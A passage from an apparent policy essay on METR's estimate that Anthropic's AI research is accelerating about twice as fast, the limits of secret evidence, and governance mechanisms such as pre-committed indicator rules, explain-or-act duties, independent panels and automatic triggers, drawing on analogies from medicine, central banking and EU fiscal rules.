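METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks assessing how fast Anthropic was improving its models and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the team judged that the pace was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but only on well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

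Even that single composite index left analysts plenty of choice. Other ways of analyzing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fit the data about equally well. Including models from all developers brought the figure down to 1.4. Someone could therefore quote 1.1 to justify waiting or 2.9 to justify acting. Replacing a dashboard with one number doesn't remove this freedom if analysts can still choose how to calculate it.

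Anthropic's staff also estimated in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating such things.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how the figures of 2 and 12 could both be roughly right, though they look contradictory. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, research output grows with the square root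 of labor, so researchers would have to get 4 to 9 times as much done. After several months they would need to get even more done, roughly 10 times as much by Cotra's estimate, because they would have used up the easy ideas sooner. Readers who saw only the two figures could have picked either one or dismissed both.

None of this complexity was secret. The table shows where secrecy came in.

| Question | What the public could read | What the public could not check |
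|---|---|---|
| Are Anthropic's models improving faster? | The benchmark estimates, from 1.1 to 2.9 | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| Is AI the cause? | METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speedup | Important reasons for that guess |
| Will the speedup continue? | METR's view that no bottleneck was holding progress back | Details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for later models |
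| How does Anthropic divide computing power between safety and capabilities? | That Anthropic dropped a planned check | The answer, which METR never verified either |

When a company keeps evidence secret, people can defend a reassuring interpretation that the full evidence would rule out. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that capabilities had jumped once and then continued to improve at the old rate. The scores of unreleased models made that argument untenable. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, also report that METR judged Anthropic's public risk report in August to have understated the acceleration overall.

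Publishing everything would not have settled the matter, though. METR's evaluators had seen the hidden evidence and still disagreed with each other. According to Brinsa, people inside Anthropic also disagreed about how large a part AI had played.

Legislators are now asking to see the evidence. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter of December 4, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused to give a House of Commons committee the unredacted report. White said the details could help other developers go faster, but accepted that withholding them "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a good reason not to publish something does not justify keeping it from a committee that would read it in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11.

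Byrne has the stronger argument, provided the committee can keep the evidence secret. Its members could then check whether METR's conclusions follow from that evidence. But they would still need a way to interpret the same ambiguities that divided METR's team, and they would probably have firmer political opinions and less technical training than the team did.

### Choosing the rule before seeing the figures

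People can pick a convenient indicator only if nobody has agreed on how to read the dashboard. Suppose officials agree in advance to respond whenever at least four of the eight indicators are alarming. With the same error rates as before, this rule would catch a real danger about 99 percent of the time and give a false alarm about 0.5 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent and 10 percent for a single indicator.

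So eight indicators with a fixed rule for when to act do much better than one, and they keep most of that advantage even if they overlap somewhat. If a shared fault made all eight show no danger one time in ten, the rule would still catch the danger about 90 percent of the time.

Medical research suggests how much difference an advance commitment can make. The health researchers Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Researchers then had to register their main outcome in advance, and only 2 of the 25 later trials found a benefit. Other things also changed over that period, but we would expect such a drop if earlier researchers had often chosen their main outcome after seeing the results, perhaps in good faith.

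Fixed rules also tend to be at least as good as experts at combining evidence. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies that compared experts' judgments with formulas, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average, and the experts did clearly better in only a small minority of the studies.

But people usually derive such formulas from many past cases, and nobody has past cases of AI research getting out of control. The error rates of 80 and 10 percent are invented, and a real committee that chose four indicators out of eight would be guessing. The rule could still be useful, because opponents would have to argue against it before they knew whether the figures would support their side.

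### Does having to explain help?

A milder remedy is to require officials to either act on an alarming report or explain publicly why they are waiting. The official in the previous section who had to sign a reply to each edition of a dashboard had a similar duty.

Christensen and Moynihan note that politicians often play down information that doesn't support the conclusion they want. In their Danish experiment, politicians who were required to justify their answers relied more on their prior attitudes and less on the figures. People who have to give reasons may put their effort into finding ones that support what they already believe.

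Britain's corporate governance code has long put a similar duty on listed companies, which must follow its provisions or explain why they don't. Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud studied 245 companies from 1998 to 2004 and found that more and more of them complied. The duty seems to have encouraged this, though pressure from investors could have raised compliance anyway. But the study also found that companies that didn't comply often gave investors standard explanations with very little information.

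The Bank of England must respond publicly when inflation crosses an exact line. If inflation is more than one percentage point away from the 2 percent target, the governor must write an open letter to the finance minister, and another three months later if it still is. Mervyn King wrote one every three months from February 2010 to February 2012. Inflation reached 5.2 percent in that time, but the Bank kept its interest rate at 0.5 percent throughout. It argued that inflation was high because of temporary causes, such as a higher sales tax and energy prices, and that raising rates would hurt a weak economy. Inflation was back at 2 percent by the end of 2013.

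The letters didn't make the Bank act, and it was probably right not to, but they did commit it to a specific explanation that people could check later. An AI official who decided to wait could likewise be required to make a prediction, such as that staff would be checking more of the AI's work within two quarters. If they weren't, the official would find it harder to give the same reason again.

An explanation matters more when somebody can reject it. Britain's Climate Change Act requires the government to tell parliament how it plans to meet its limits on emissions. In July 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's plan lacked the detail the law required and ordered it to produce a fuller one. The court could make the government explain its plan properly, but a fuller explanation does not by itself cut emissions. The case also took months, and in the 17-month scenario a six-month case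 would take up about a third of the time available.

### One answer from one body

Governments could also ask an independent body to read the indicators and announce a single conclusion. In Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), Jen Easterly, who led the US cybersecurity agency from 2021 to 2025, proposes something close to this. A council of AI companies and security officials would meet every week, consider the most dangerous plausible explanation of the latest signs, and send its assessment to one senior White House official, who would be accountable for what happened next. The council wouldn't be fully independent of the companies, but it would include them because they have the information.

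For decades, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research has decided when a US recession began by looking at several indicators, including jobs, income and production, rather than using an official formula. People widely accept the committee's verdicts, but the verdicts are slow to arrive. On December 1, 2008, after a financial crisis had brought down Lehman Brothers, the committee announced that a recession had started in December 2007.

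A fixed rule would have been faster. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending people money automatically when the average unemployment rate over three months rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. That rule would have signaled a recession by the spring of 2008. It also signaled one in the summer of 2024, although the economy kept growing, and Sahm said at the time that she didn't think a recession had begun. The committee is better at avoiding false alarms, but an AI panel that took a year to decide would use up most of the 17 months.

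A panel could give provisional answers sooner if it had to publish on fixed dates and say how confident it was. METR did something similar when it reported an estimate of "around twice" with a range of 1.3 to 3, even though its team disagreed.

### When doing nothing lets the response go ahead

The strongest remedy is to have a response take effect automatically unless officials vote or sign an order to stop it, as with the American base closures. Someone who pointed to a reassuring indicator would then have to persuade others to stop the response, which would go ahead if officials couldn't agree.

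The European Union tried this with government deficits. Since 2011, if the European Commission recommends fining a eurozone country that has failed to bring its deficit under control, the fine takes effect unless a large majority of governments votes against it. In July 2016 the governments agreed that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits. The Commission then recommended a fine of zero, citing the countries' difficult economic circumstances and the reforms they had made.

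The automatic rule had moved the decision to the Commission, which found its own reasons not to act. With AI, whoever certifies that four of the eight indicators are alarming would face the same pressure, and might hesitate as the hunger analysts seem to have done near their threshold. A law could make it harder to avoid triggering the response by fixing the method of calculation in advance, so that nobody could choose between 1.1 and 2.9 afterward. It could also count any figure that a company withholds from the evaluators as alarming, so that withholding four would be enough to trigger the response.
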